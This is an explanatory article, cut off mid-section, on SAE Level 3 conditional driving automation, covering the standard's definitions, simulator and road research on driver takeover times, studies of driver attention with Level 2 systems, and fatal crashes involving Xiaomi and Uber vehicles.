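# Why Level 3 Conditional Driving Automation Proved a Troublesome Middle Level

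## What is Level 3, and what does it ask of the driver?

Level 3, or conditional driving automation, is the middle level of the standard scale of driving automation. A Level 3 car does all the driving under set conditions, typically on a motorway. The person in the driver's seat may look away from the road, which the industry calls "eyes-off" driving, but must take over when the car signals. Level 3 sits between the assistance systems now common in new cars, which steer and brake while the driver watches the road, and robotaxis, which need nobody at the wheel. Carmakers have had little success with it. Google and Ford decided to skip the level, Audi built a system for it and never switched it on, and Mercedes-Benz won narrow approvals for one and later withdrew it.

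SAE International, an engineers' association that writes technical standards for vehicles, publishes the scale as document J3016. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, has six levels, which differ in how they divide the work between the car and the person.

| Level | Name (2021) | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road and responds | Who handles the fallback | Where it works |
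|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | n/a |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver and car (one each) | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Car | Driver | Driver | Set conditions |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Car | Car | The person, on request | Set conditions |
| 4 | High driving automation | Car | Car | Car | Set conditions |
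| 5 | Full driving automation | Car | Car | Car | Wherever a person could drive |

The levels in this table apply to whichever feature is switched on, so one car can have a Level 2 motorway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam system and a Level 4 parking valet. "A Level 3 car" is shorthand for a car with a Level 3 feature engaged. The manufacturer assigns the level according to what it designed the feature to do, and SAE International holds that no test or set of tests could conclusively establish it.

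### The terms

The driving task (the "dynamic driving task" in the standard) is everything a driver does from moment to moment: steering, accelerating, braking, spotting and reacting to other vehicles and hazards, planning manoeuvres, and signalling. It does not include choosing the destination or departure time.

A system's operating conditions (its "operational design domain") are the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it is designed to work. One of SAE's examples is a motorway with slow traffic, fair weather, good lane markings and no roadworks. A Level 3 system has to check these limits itself and must not run outside them. The limits can be fuzzy in practice. SAE describes a system that needs visible lane lines but can cross a short stretch where they have worn away by using its map and following the car in front. When the lines later disappear for longer, the system asks the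 driver to take over.

The takeover request, which SAE calls a "request to intervene", is an alert telling the person to take over promptly. In the fallback that must follow, either someone continues driving or the vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the chance of a crash when the trip cannot safely continue. The obvious example is a car parked on the hard shoulder with its hazard lamps flashing, but a stop in the lane can also count.

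The person who must respond is the fallback-ready user, who must be qualified and able to drive. This user must also be "receptive", which SAE International distinguishes from monitoring. People can notice a fire alarm or a ringing telephone without having monitored it beforehand. Similarly, the fallback-ready user must notice the car's alerts but need not supervise the car.

The phrase "eyes-off" tends to hide a second duty. The fallback-ready user must also react to vehicle failures that anyone in the seat would feel, whether or not the system issues a request to take over. If a front tyre bursts and the car pulls hard to the left, they should take the wheel and get the car to the shoulder. They are not expected to notice that the glass has dropped out of a door mirror. Once they have taken over, they decide whether to drive on or stop.

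These roles do not depend on what a particular person is doing. Under J3016, someone who has "improperly fallen asleep" in a Level 3 car is still its fallback-ready user. The standard specifies what that person is supposed to do, but safety depends on whether people do it.

### The two boundaries

The move from Level 2 to Level 3 transfers the duty to watch the road from the driver to the car. Systems at both levels steer, and some Level 2 systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise, also let the driver let go of the wheel on suitable roads. Barbara Wendling, who chaired the J3016 committee, explained in a 2021 interview with SAE International's magazine editors that Super Cruise is Level 2 because it does not guarantee a warning when something goes wrong, so a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. The driver must catch the objects and events that a Level 2 system cannot recognise.

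A Level 3 system cannot rely on the driver to catch its mistakes, so within its operating conditions it must detect and respond to everything that matters, including emergencies. Wendling said bluntly that handing over control in the middle of a safety-critical, time-critical situation "doesn't make sense". The car has to deal with the emergency first and pass control afterwards. She was equally critical of "Level 2+", a trade name for advanced Level 2 systems that is not part of the standard. If the person has to keep watching because the system sometimes gets things wrong, the system is Level 2.

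The driver is responsible for the fallback at Level 3, and the car is responsible for it at Level 4. Under the 2021 edition of SAE International's standard, a Level 3 system can keep driving "for at least several seconds" after it requests a takeover. The person is then expected to drive or bring the car to a safe stop. The request must be "timely" and leave "sufficient time" for an appropriate response, and the system switches itself off "an appropriate time" afterwards. SAE International doesn't quantify any of these terms. This fits the document's purpose of classifying systems rather than setting requirements for them, but it leaves the standard without evidence for its assumption that several seconds can be enough.

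The second boundary is less clear than the first, because a Level 3 car may perform the fallback some of the time. If a sensor fails next to a clear hard shoulder, the car may pull over and stop by itself. If the same failure happens on a bridge without a shoulder, the car may be unable to do this and will need the person. Wendling used this case to explain why such a car stays at Level 3. A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is needed, and the standard rules out the label "partial" Level 4 for a system that can do so in most situations but not all.

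So in ordinary driving, a Level 3 system has to do as much as a Level 4 system with the same operating conditions. The manufacturer does not have to guarantee that the system can bring the drive to a safe end when conditions change or something breaks, but only because a person is available to do it.

A Level 3 system must give up control as soon as the driver asks for it, because the driver may have felt a fault that the system does not monitor, such as a broken suspension part. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example until it has finished a tight bend.

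### One closed lane at three levels

Suppose a car is in heavy, slow traffic on a motorway. Some way ahead, a crash has closed its lane, and emergency workers are directing vehicles around the wreck.

At Level 2 the driver must notice a crash ahead and respond to it. The car may well detect the slowing vehicle in front and brake for it, but it may not recognise cones, a police officer's hand signals or a damaged car lying at an odd angle. The driver has to see these, work out where the traffic is going and steer there, possibly without any warning from the car. If the driver does nothing, the standard does not guarantee that the car will respond, and the car may continue along a closed lane. Automatic emergency braking might step in at the last moment, though SAE classes it as a separate safety system rather than driving automation. Some Level 2 cars will also brake to a halt if the driver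 stops showing signs of supervision, but they do so because of the driver's inattention, not the crash.

A Level 3 car whose operating conditions cover traffic jams but not crash scenes must notice when it is approaching a crash. It then issues a takeover request and keeps driving for at least several seconds, perhaps slowing down. The person looks up from a film or an email, works out what is happening, takes the wheel and drives around the wreck. SAE International uses almost the same example and points out that the car does not need to reach a minimal risk condition, since a human driver continues the trip.

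If the person does not respond, J3016 does not require the car to be able to get itself to safety. The car may have what SAE calls a failure mitigation strategy. J3016's example is a controlled stop in the current lane with the hazard lamps on. SAE treats this as a vehicle function separate from the fallback, and J3016 does not require it, although the UN rule for approving such cars does require a response of this kind. In this example, the stop would leave a stationary car in a live motorway lane, close to people working at a crash.

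In a worse case, the car fails to detect the closure at all and issues no takeover request. The driver might have seen the cones, but has been told there is no need to watch the road.

At Level 4 the car must both detect the problem and respond to it. If lane closures fall within its operating conditions, it drives around the crash. If they do not, it performs the fallback itself, ideally by leaving the traffic lanes before it stops. It may sound an alert inviting the person to drive on, but this is not a takeover request in SAE's sense, because safety does not depend on the response, and someone who sleeps through it only loses time. A Level 4 car might still end up stopped in its lane, like the Level 3 car with the unresponsive user, but its designers had to plan for an absent or sleeping person, whereas a Level 3 design relies on the user to take over when asked.

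### Where the level came from

Level 3 was defined before any car offered it. Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) classified levels of automation in a July 2013 report on the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and SAE International acknowledges that it "largely adopted" those levels. SAE's committee added a sixth level for full automation, changed the names, and supplied terms such as "dynamic driving task" and "minimal risk condition". In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, had published its own scale, numbered 0 to 4, in May 2013. Its Level 3 also allowed drivers to stop watching, provided they remained available to take over after a comfortable transition. NHTSA's parent body, the US Department of Transportation, later used SAE's six levels in its automated vehicles policy. The trade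 magazine Heavy Duty Trucking judged that this made SAE's J3016 the de facto global standard.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving*, first published in January 2014, concentrated on conditional, high and full automation and described the lower levels only as points of reference. The early wording of Level 4, reprinted in Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation*, mentioned a human driver who might fail to respond to a request, a phrase that critics later singled out. SAE revised the taxonomy in 2016 and 2018. The 2016 revision, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, kept the names, numbers and functional distinctions of 2014.

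The 2021 revision, which SAE wrote jointly with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), kept Level 3 but clarified the boundary between it and Level 4. To do this, it discussed Level 3 cars that can sometimes stop themselves and added terms for people who help a vehicle remotely. Wendling gave the example of a driverless car stuck behind a double-parked vehicle that it can pass only by crossing a solid line. If someone in a control room steers the car past with a joystick, the system is Level 3, because it relies on a human to drive. If that person only sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre, the system is Level 4. Under the revision, a fallback-ready user therefore no longer has to be in the car.

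Outsiders still find the middle of the scale hard to follow, as Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) document at length in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. SAE International has since rewritten the labels in a new edition of its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), which the standards seller Nimonik lists as the current revision, dated 20 September 2026. The Level 3 label has changed from "Conditional Driving Automation" to "Automated driving under defined conditions", with a note that human driving is needed "following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction". The label now includes both of the person's duties, which are to respond to an alert and to respond to an evident malfunction such as a burst tyre. The matching line for Level 4 reads that human driving is "not needed to mitigate risk".

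Those labels put the two boundaries in the same places as before. SAE International cautions that the definitions are in the body of the standard, not in the labels. The catalogue entry reproduces only the scope statement, so it does not show whether the promise of "at least several seconds" is still in the revised standard. The scope now includes a plain statement that J3016 is not a safety standard.

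## How long does a driver need to take back control?

SAE's standard says the person in a Level 3 car must get "at least several seconds" to take over, but it gives no exact number. Since the early 2010s, researchers have tried to measure how long drivers need, mostly by distracting people in driving simulators and then sounding an alarm. The average driver in these experiments is steering or braking again within about three seconds, but takes longer to understand the traffic. The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash.

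### From the alarm to steady driving

A driver who is playing a game on a tablet when the takeover request comes has to notice the signal, look up, put the tablet down, and get their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals. They must also work out what is happening on the road, decide whether to brake or steer, carry out that decision, and then steady the car. ISO's technical report *Road vehicles — Human performance and state in the context of automated driving* (2020) divides the driver's transition into sensory, motor and cognitive changes and treats steadying the car as a separate phase. The steps overlap, so a driver can grip the wheel while still making sense of the scene.

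Drivers complete the physical steps of taking over well before the mental ones. In the simulator study *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, 60 people aged 20 to 76 took over from an automated car after secondary tasks of varying difficulty. Ninety percent of the distracted drivers had looked up after three to four seconds, had their hands and feet on the controls after six to seven, and had switched the automation off after seven to eight. Glances at the mirror and the speedometer came only after 12 to 15 seconds. Many of the drivers therefore drove for at least four seconds without having checked what was behind them or how fast they were going.

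One likely reason is that reaching for the wheel is close to a reflex. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, cites evidence that the time people need to get physically ready varies little between scenarios. Complicated traffic scenes take longer to understand. Many researchers therefore measure the time to the first deliberate input, usually a steering angle above 2 degrees or a brake pedal position beyond 10%. Measuring to the first touch gives shorter times for the same behaviour. Drivers may make even a deliberate input with a poor understanding of the situation, as an early and much-copied experiment showed.

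### The main experiments

For *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues put 32 BMW employees in a moving-base simulator at 120 km/h, gave them a visual search task on a screen, and told them the automation was flawless. After about 14 minutes the vehicle ahead swerved away, revealing a crash in the lane, and at that moment the participant's car sounded a takeover request. Half the participants had five seconds before impact and half had seven.

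Drivers given five seconds to take back control first braked after 2.1 seconds on average and first steered after 2.3, compared with 3.1 and 3.7 seconds for drivers given seven. The seven-second group used some of the extra time to look and decide, and still had more left for the manoeuvre. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The middle lane was empty in the simulation, but on a real road a driver who didn't look could have hit a car in the blind spot. Three drivers in the five-second group unnecessarily stopped completely or swerved onto the hard shoulder.

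The researchers ran the same scene with people who had been driving manually throughout. Drivers returning from automation had peak accelerations two to three times as high: 6.8 against 2.9 m/s² with five seconds, and 5.7 against 1.8 m/s² with seven. The two automated groups did not differ significantly, so the extra two seconds did not clearly make the manoeuvre gentler. The groups were small and consisted mostly of young carmaker staff (28 usable automated drives and 13 manual ones), so the exact values deserve little weight. Later experimenters nonetheless adopted seven seconds as a common warning time.

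iMotions, a research-software company, summarises a simulator experiment in which drivers who had been watching a video got two, five or eight seconds' notice of a road hazard. Few of the drivers given two seconds got past it safely, while most of the others did.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how long drivers take to settle after taking back control. They analysed data from 37 experienced drivers, aged 28 to 67, on a simulated motorway at 70 mph. In one drive the automation switched off after every six minutes of use. In another it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the road for ten seconds or more. In both cases drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume meaningful control, and their steering steadied only after 35 to 40 seconds. Their eyes wandered more after the second kind of switch-off, which they could not predict.

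Merat and colleagues suggested that about 40 seconds might be what NHTSA's early definition of Level 3 meant by a comfortable transition. That seems generous, because unsteady steering doesn't necessarily cause a crash, and many people in other experiments avoided an obstacle in far less time. Unsteady steering matters most when the driver takes over just before something difficult, such as a narrow lane through roadworks.

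An imminent threat also makes people hurry. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured takeover times without one. According to EE World's *Over to You, Automation* (2017), their participants were 26 men and women aged 20 to 52. They either read a newspaper or watched the road while a simulated car drove at 70 mph, until the car asked them to take over with nothing in the way. Times were longer than in earlier research, and The Irish Times reported in *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show* that they ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Much of that range probably reflects how long people choose to take when they have no reason to hurry, so 25.7 seconds doesn't measure how quickly the slowest participant could have taken over in an emergency.

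Drivers seem to take back control better when they have more notice. In *Getting the Driver back into the Loop*, Pampel, Large and colleagues compared 5 seconds' notice with 50 among 16 people. After the longer notice, drivers controlled their speed better and were more aware of their surroundings.

### What makes a takeover slower or faster

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), the broadest attempt to explain the differences, gathered 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range comes from how the experiments were set up. In one of the faster experiments, people only had to brake for a bright red stop sign, while in the slowest they had a 60-second countdown.

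To isolate single causes, Zhang and colleagues compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment.

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer warning instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no other task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic around the car | +0.49 s |
| Visual task without a handheld device | +0.29 s |
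| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Audible or vibrating alert instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of alert rest on five studies or fewer each.

The first line of the table looks odd because it reflects how quickly drivers choose to take over, not how quickly they can. When they have time, people check their mirrors and shift in the seat before they take the wheel. A short takeover time can therefore be a bad sign, because it tends to go with an emergency and a rough manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues concluded that engineers should try to give drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, and should not treat a low average takeover time as a goal.

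Handheld devices slow the response largely because drivers have to move their arms back to the wheel. Watching a fixed screen with empty hands delays them much less. Zhang and colleagues would ban handheld devices in any car that might issue an urgent takeover request. Such a ban would make Level 3 less appealing, since many drivers would most like to pick up their phones.

Practice shortens takeover time by a full second, which is a reason for caution about laboratory results. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so many of the takeovers were not their first. A car owner might go months between takeover requests. Experiments that last an hour or so also cannot detect any loss of attention that develops over weeks of use.

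Drivers take longer to take back control in heavier traffic because they have more to look at before acting. In results tabulated by Liang and colleagues, young drivers with no other task needed an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. The effect of age is less clear. In one experiment in the same table, older drivers took 4.33 seconds after reading and younger drivers took 3.61, but another experiment found almost no difference. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect either, even though some of their studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Older drivers may make up for slower reactions by taking over sooner than they need to and by getting less absorbed in other tasks.

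The evidence on sleep is much weaker. The extra 1.19 seconds in the table is for people with their eyes closed, who may have been wide awake. Zhang and colleagues left drowsiness out of their models because many papers did not record it. People are often groggy when they wake, so the delay after real sleep is probably longer than 1.19 seconds, but these few studies cannot show by how much. The ISO report notes that people commonly regard sleep as unacceptable at Levels 2 and 3, but a driver with nothing to do for an hour in a comfortable car could easily fall asleep.

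### Takeovers in real cars

Nearly all of these results come from simulators, where a mistake can't hurt anyone. Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car.

*Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), a report for NHTSA, describes a large test-track project. In its third experiment, people rode in a prototype Level 3 Lexus on a test track in Virginia, with a tablet computer to occupy them. Some alerts were urgent from the start, while others became more urgent in stages. Across the project, handovers worked best when people could hear or feel the alerts as well as see them.

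Blanco and colleagues timed drivers' responses to the staged alerts both from the first mild notice and from the start of the urgent phase. The starting point matters because a driver who hears a mild notice may sensibly finish a sentence before responding, so counting from that notice can produce a very long takeover time for someone who was never in danger.

Figures from the road can mislead in the other direction. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, with a mean takeover time of only 1.14 seconds, less than half the figure in the meta-analysis. But manufacturers' test drivers are trained and sit ready to correct a prototype, unlike a customer who is answering email. The comparison does show that simulator times do not carry over directly to the road.

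Some recent road cars give the driver very little notice. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, a 2025 paper on real-vehicle tests, covers cases in which two cars reached the limits of their steering systems and drifted out of their lanes. The cars alerted the driver 0.47 and 0.56 seconds before leaving the lane, which is too late to help anyone who is not already watching.

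### Why the average is the wrong number

A warning time long enough for the average driver is too short for a large share of the others. Takeover times cluster at the fast end, with a long tail of slower ones. Zhang and colleagues found that a log-normal curve, which has this lopsided shape, fitted their data better than a bell curve.

An average takeover time can hide a small share of very slow responses, as a hypothetical but plausible case shows. If takeover times followed a log-normal distribution with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5, a spread similar to that in several of the experiments, half the drivers would respond within 2.7 seconds. About one in 50 would not have responded after 7 seconds, and about one in 370 would not have responded after 10. In a fleet of cars that made 100,000 takeover requests a day, about 270 requests would still be unanswered after 10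 seconds. Most of those would not end in a crash, because the car might slow down or the lane ahead might be clear.

The slowest takeovers are probably slower than these experiments show, because some participants never reacted at all and, with no takeover time to report, dropped out of the averages. Zhang and colleagues also point out that accidents may come from extreme cases such as a sleeping driver, and that their analysis cannot set a safe warning time. Based on the newspaper experiment, Stanton and his team similarly urge designers to look at the whole range of times in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

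The warning times that researchers recommend already include a large margin. In the experiments Liang and colleagues compare, drivers take over in 2.65 seconds on average. The recommended warning times range from 5 to 15 seconds and exceed the takeover time by an average of 6 seconds. The margin covers slow responders and the manoeuvre, which comes after the takeover time ends.

Drivers may treat an early request as a false alarm because they look up and see nothing wrong, so making every warning very long would not solve the problem. Liang and colleagues propose that the car predict how long that driver needs on that road at that moment, then add a buffer. The car has to make this prediction before it issues the request, and the prediction is most likely to be wrong for the unusual drivers who need the extra time most. A cabin camera can check where the driver is looking, but detecting whether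 the driver has understood the scene is much harder.

### How much road the seconds use up

Distance is speed multiplied by time. To get metres, divide the speed in km/h by 3.6 and multiply by the seconds. For a car that holds its speed:

| Speed | 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m | 667 m |
| 95 km/h | 79 m | 185 m | 264 m | 1,056 m |
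| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m | 1,444 m |

The UN rule for approving Level 3 cars is also built around ten seconds. Carmakers' long-range radar and lidar (laser scanning) units typically reach 200 to 300 metres in good conditions. With a range of 250 metres, a car gets 15 seconds of notice at 60 km/h, about 9.5 at 95 km/h and just under 7 at 130 km/h. Sensors can therefore give the driver more than ten seconds in a traffic jam, but not at full motorway speed unless the car does something else to gain time.

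Those ranges are also optimistic. A sensor may pick up an object well before the software can tell a stationary car from a bridge or a sign, and a bend, a crest or a lorry in front can cut the view to a fraction of the nominal range. Gold and colleagues designed their experiment so that the vehicle ahead hid the crash until the last moment.

The car can give the driver more time by braking. If it slows from 130 km/h at a steady, fairly gentle 2 m/s², it covers 261 metres in ten seconds instead of 361, and its speed drops to 58 km/h. A system that does this handles part of the emergency itself, which brings it closer to Level 4. Planned handovers are easier. The ISO report separates long-term limits, such as a motorway exit that the car knows about well in advance, from mid-term ones, such as roadworks that it cannot handle. Sensor range is a problem for mid-term limits, especially when the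 roadworks are newer than the map.

### The Xiaomi crash in March 2025

A fatal crash in China involved similar roadworks. The car was a Xiaomi SU7 running Navigate on Autopilot, a Level 2 system, and Xiaomi published times from its log. They show how few seconds a late warning leaves the driver. The crash is not evidence of whether a Level 3 system would have worked, because the driver was supposed to be watching the road throughout.

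On the night of 29 March 2025, the SU7 was on an expressway in Anhui province. The system came on at 10:27:17 pm, with the car travelling at 116 km/h (Gizmochina, 2025). This was the base model, which relied on cameras and had no lidar. During the drive, the car issued alerts because the driver apparently was not holding the wheel (Fortune, 2025). At 10:44:24, just over 17 minutes after coming on, the system detected an obstacle in a section where repairs had shifted traffic into another lane.

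KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash* reports from the logs that the car warned of the obstacle, the driver took over within a second, and the car hit a concrete barrier at 97 km/h about three seconds later. All three people on board died. TechNode (2025) counts no more than three seconds from the warning to the impact, so the driver may have had even less time.

At 116 km/h a car covers 32 metres every second. Allowing for the braking, the warning came somewhere between 90 and 120 metres before the barrier. A full emergency stop from that speed takes about 65 metres on a dry road at 8 m/s², and one second of reaction adds 32, so even a perfect response would have needed nearly 100 metres.

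This driver took over in about a second, well under the meta-analysis mean of 2.72 seconds, but the car still had about 70% of its original kinetic energy when it reached the barrier. To give ten seconds' notice, the system would have had to recognise the roadworks from 322 metres away at the same speed, or slow the car long before the driver took over. Chinese regulators responded by moving to finalise stricter safety rules for driver-assistance systems, according to OECD's *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025).

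## Do people stay ready to drive while the car drives itself?

Takeover experiments are too short to show how weeks of uneventful driving affect drivers' attention. Other researchers have filmed drivers for a month at a time or surprised them on test tracks, and crash investigators have reconstructed what drivers were doing before fatal collisions. Most of this work concerns Level 2 drivers who fail to watch the road. It applies only in part to Level 3, where drivers are free to look away and the danger is that they then cannot respond properly.

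### Why attention fades

The classic account of the problem, *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers who think people are unreliable will automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not automate. The operator must also watch the machine and take over when it goes wrong. Because the machine does the easy parts of the job, the operator loses the practice that made the hard parts manageable.

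People are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance research, which showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring. But someone has to notice when the alarm stops working, and an operator who has seen it work for months probably won't. Having operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

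An experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be out of practice when the machine fails, and handling the failure is likely to take more skill than usual. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the most operator training, because they give people so little practice. Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what is happening. She noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process, while a driver looking up from a film has only a few seconds.

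When people steer, their eyes guide their hands. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, describes how this link breaks when the car steers itself. It cites an earlier experiment in which drivers with automatic steering looked further ahead than manual drivers but drove less steadily after taking back control.

Trust makes this worse. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reviews studies of industrial monitoring, air traffic control and aviation. They all describe "automation complacency", in which people check a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. People are also worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. So drivers can become worse at supervising a system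 as it becomes more reliable, even though relaxing after a thousand uneventful miles is a fairly reasonable response to experience.

### A month with a Level 2 car

The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tested whether drivers relax in this way on ordinary roads. They lent Volvo S90s to ten volunteers for four weeks and filmed every trip (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*). The cars had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, and Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that also keeps the car centred in its lane but requires the driver to keep their hands on the wheel. The longer people used Pilot Assist, the more often they picked up a phone or let go of the wheel, while cruise control alone had no such effect.

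IIHS first announced results for 20 drivers, then found errors in how its staff had coded the Volvo footage. It recoded the footage and dropped the ten people who had driven another make. The corrected notice on IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gives the often-repeated figures. After a month, drivers were more than three times as likely to be disengaged as at the start and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel.

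*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed those ten drivers and added 19 more, for a total of about 8,600 miles on motorways and similar roads. Volvo's dealers updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table shows the percentage of driving time each group spent on tasks such as eating, grooming, or handling a phone or the car's controls.

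| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist in weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (the original ten) | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| B (ten drivers) | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| C (nine drivers) | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, groups A and B spent less of their driving on other tasks with Pilot Assist than when driving manually, perhaps because they didn't yet trust it, but in the last two weeks they spent more. Group B's drivers kept at least one hand on the wheel almost all the time and still spent about a quarter of their later Pilot Assist driving on other tasks, so hands on the wheel are a poor sign of attention.

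The last column shows that some of these results are based on very little driving. Group A's later weeks include one hour of Pilot Assist, and group B's include about 36 minutes. In the reanalysis, the well-known factor of 17 compares the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist and with manual control in the same two weeks, and its plausible range is 3 to 88. Compared with the first two weeks, the odds rose nearly tenfold. As a share of time, hands-off driving rose from 0.5% to 6.2% of Pilot Assist use, or less than four minutes per hour.

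Group C, which used Pilot Assist for about 26 hours, gives firmer evidence that drivers do other things more when Level 2 is on, but its behaviour barely changed over the month. Its members did a lot of motorway driving, had the newest software and attended a training session that stressed the system's benefits, so the researchers could not tell which of these mattered. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (2025), suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may speed up the change. That would be a problem for Level 3, which is designed to operate on the roads where it works best.

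### Drivers who looked and still crashed

Looking at the road is not enough to keep drivers ready if they expect the car to deal with whatever is there. Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), all at Volvo Cars, ran three test-track experiments with 106 drivers for *Automation Expectation Mismatch*. This result came from two of the experiments, with 76 drivers, which *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail.

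Participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 while a safety driver in the back seat stood in for the automation. They followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. The researchers had told them to supervise the system and warned that it might not handle things such as objects in the lane. Sixty had received classroom training on its limits. Anyone who looked away too long or too often got a reminder. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing either a stationary inflatable car or a garbage bag about 60 metres, or three seconds, ahead. The Volvo did not brake or give a warning.

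Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit an object while looking at it. Some never put their hands on the wheel, but the 30 drivers who had to keep their hands on it throughout crashed about as often as the others. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Reminders to watch the road did keep drivers' eyes on it, so Victor and colleagues concluded that drivers did not understand that they had to act themselves.

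All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the car, but they rated their trust afterwards and may well have been trying to explain the crash. People on a test track, with an experimenter in the back seat, may also assume that nobody will let them get hurt. For these reasons, the 28% crash rate may not apply on a public road, but the mistake is real. Bainbridge had advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but this one kept driving smoothly towards the object.

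### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a self-driving car, but its prototype needed a safety operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and be ready to intervene at any moment. The operator therefore had much the same duty as a Level 2 driver, but she was at work and had three weeks of training.

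The car was travelling at 45 mph and had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard when braking could no longer prevent a crash, and relied on the operator instead. The operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about one second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

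The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding and could have avoided the crash. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and that much repetition is very likely to build trust in the system.

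The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had forbidden phones, told operators to hover their hands over the wheel, and fitted cameras facing them. Supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, and Uber dismissed nine of them and retrained nine. About five months before the crash, Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one, which removed a colleague who could have watched the road and might have objected to the television show.

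Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. With emergency braking on and the driver doing nothing, the car avoided her in 17 and slowed to under 10 mph in the other three. This ordinary safety feature would probably have done better than the trained person Uber paid to watch.

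Investigators studied the crash because it was fatal, so it cannot show how often operators stop watching. The 18 phone violations are better evidence that this was common, and the true number was probably higher because checks were rare. Google and Ford had also seen inattention in their own trials, which influenced their decisions to skip Level 3.

### The MIT study of Tesla drivers

The best evidence that drivers do stay ready comes from MIT, where Lex Fridman and his team recorded Tesla owners using Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), they reported that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", meaning they paid enough attention to deal with trouble when it came. The team examined 18,928 occasions when Autopilot was switched off and marked those that involved a "tricky situation", one that was challenging for the system.

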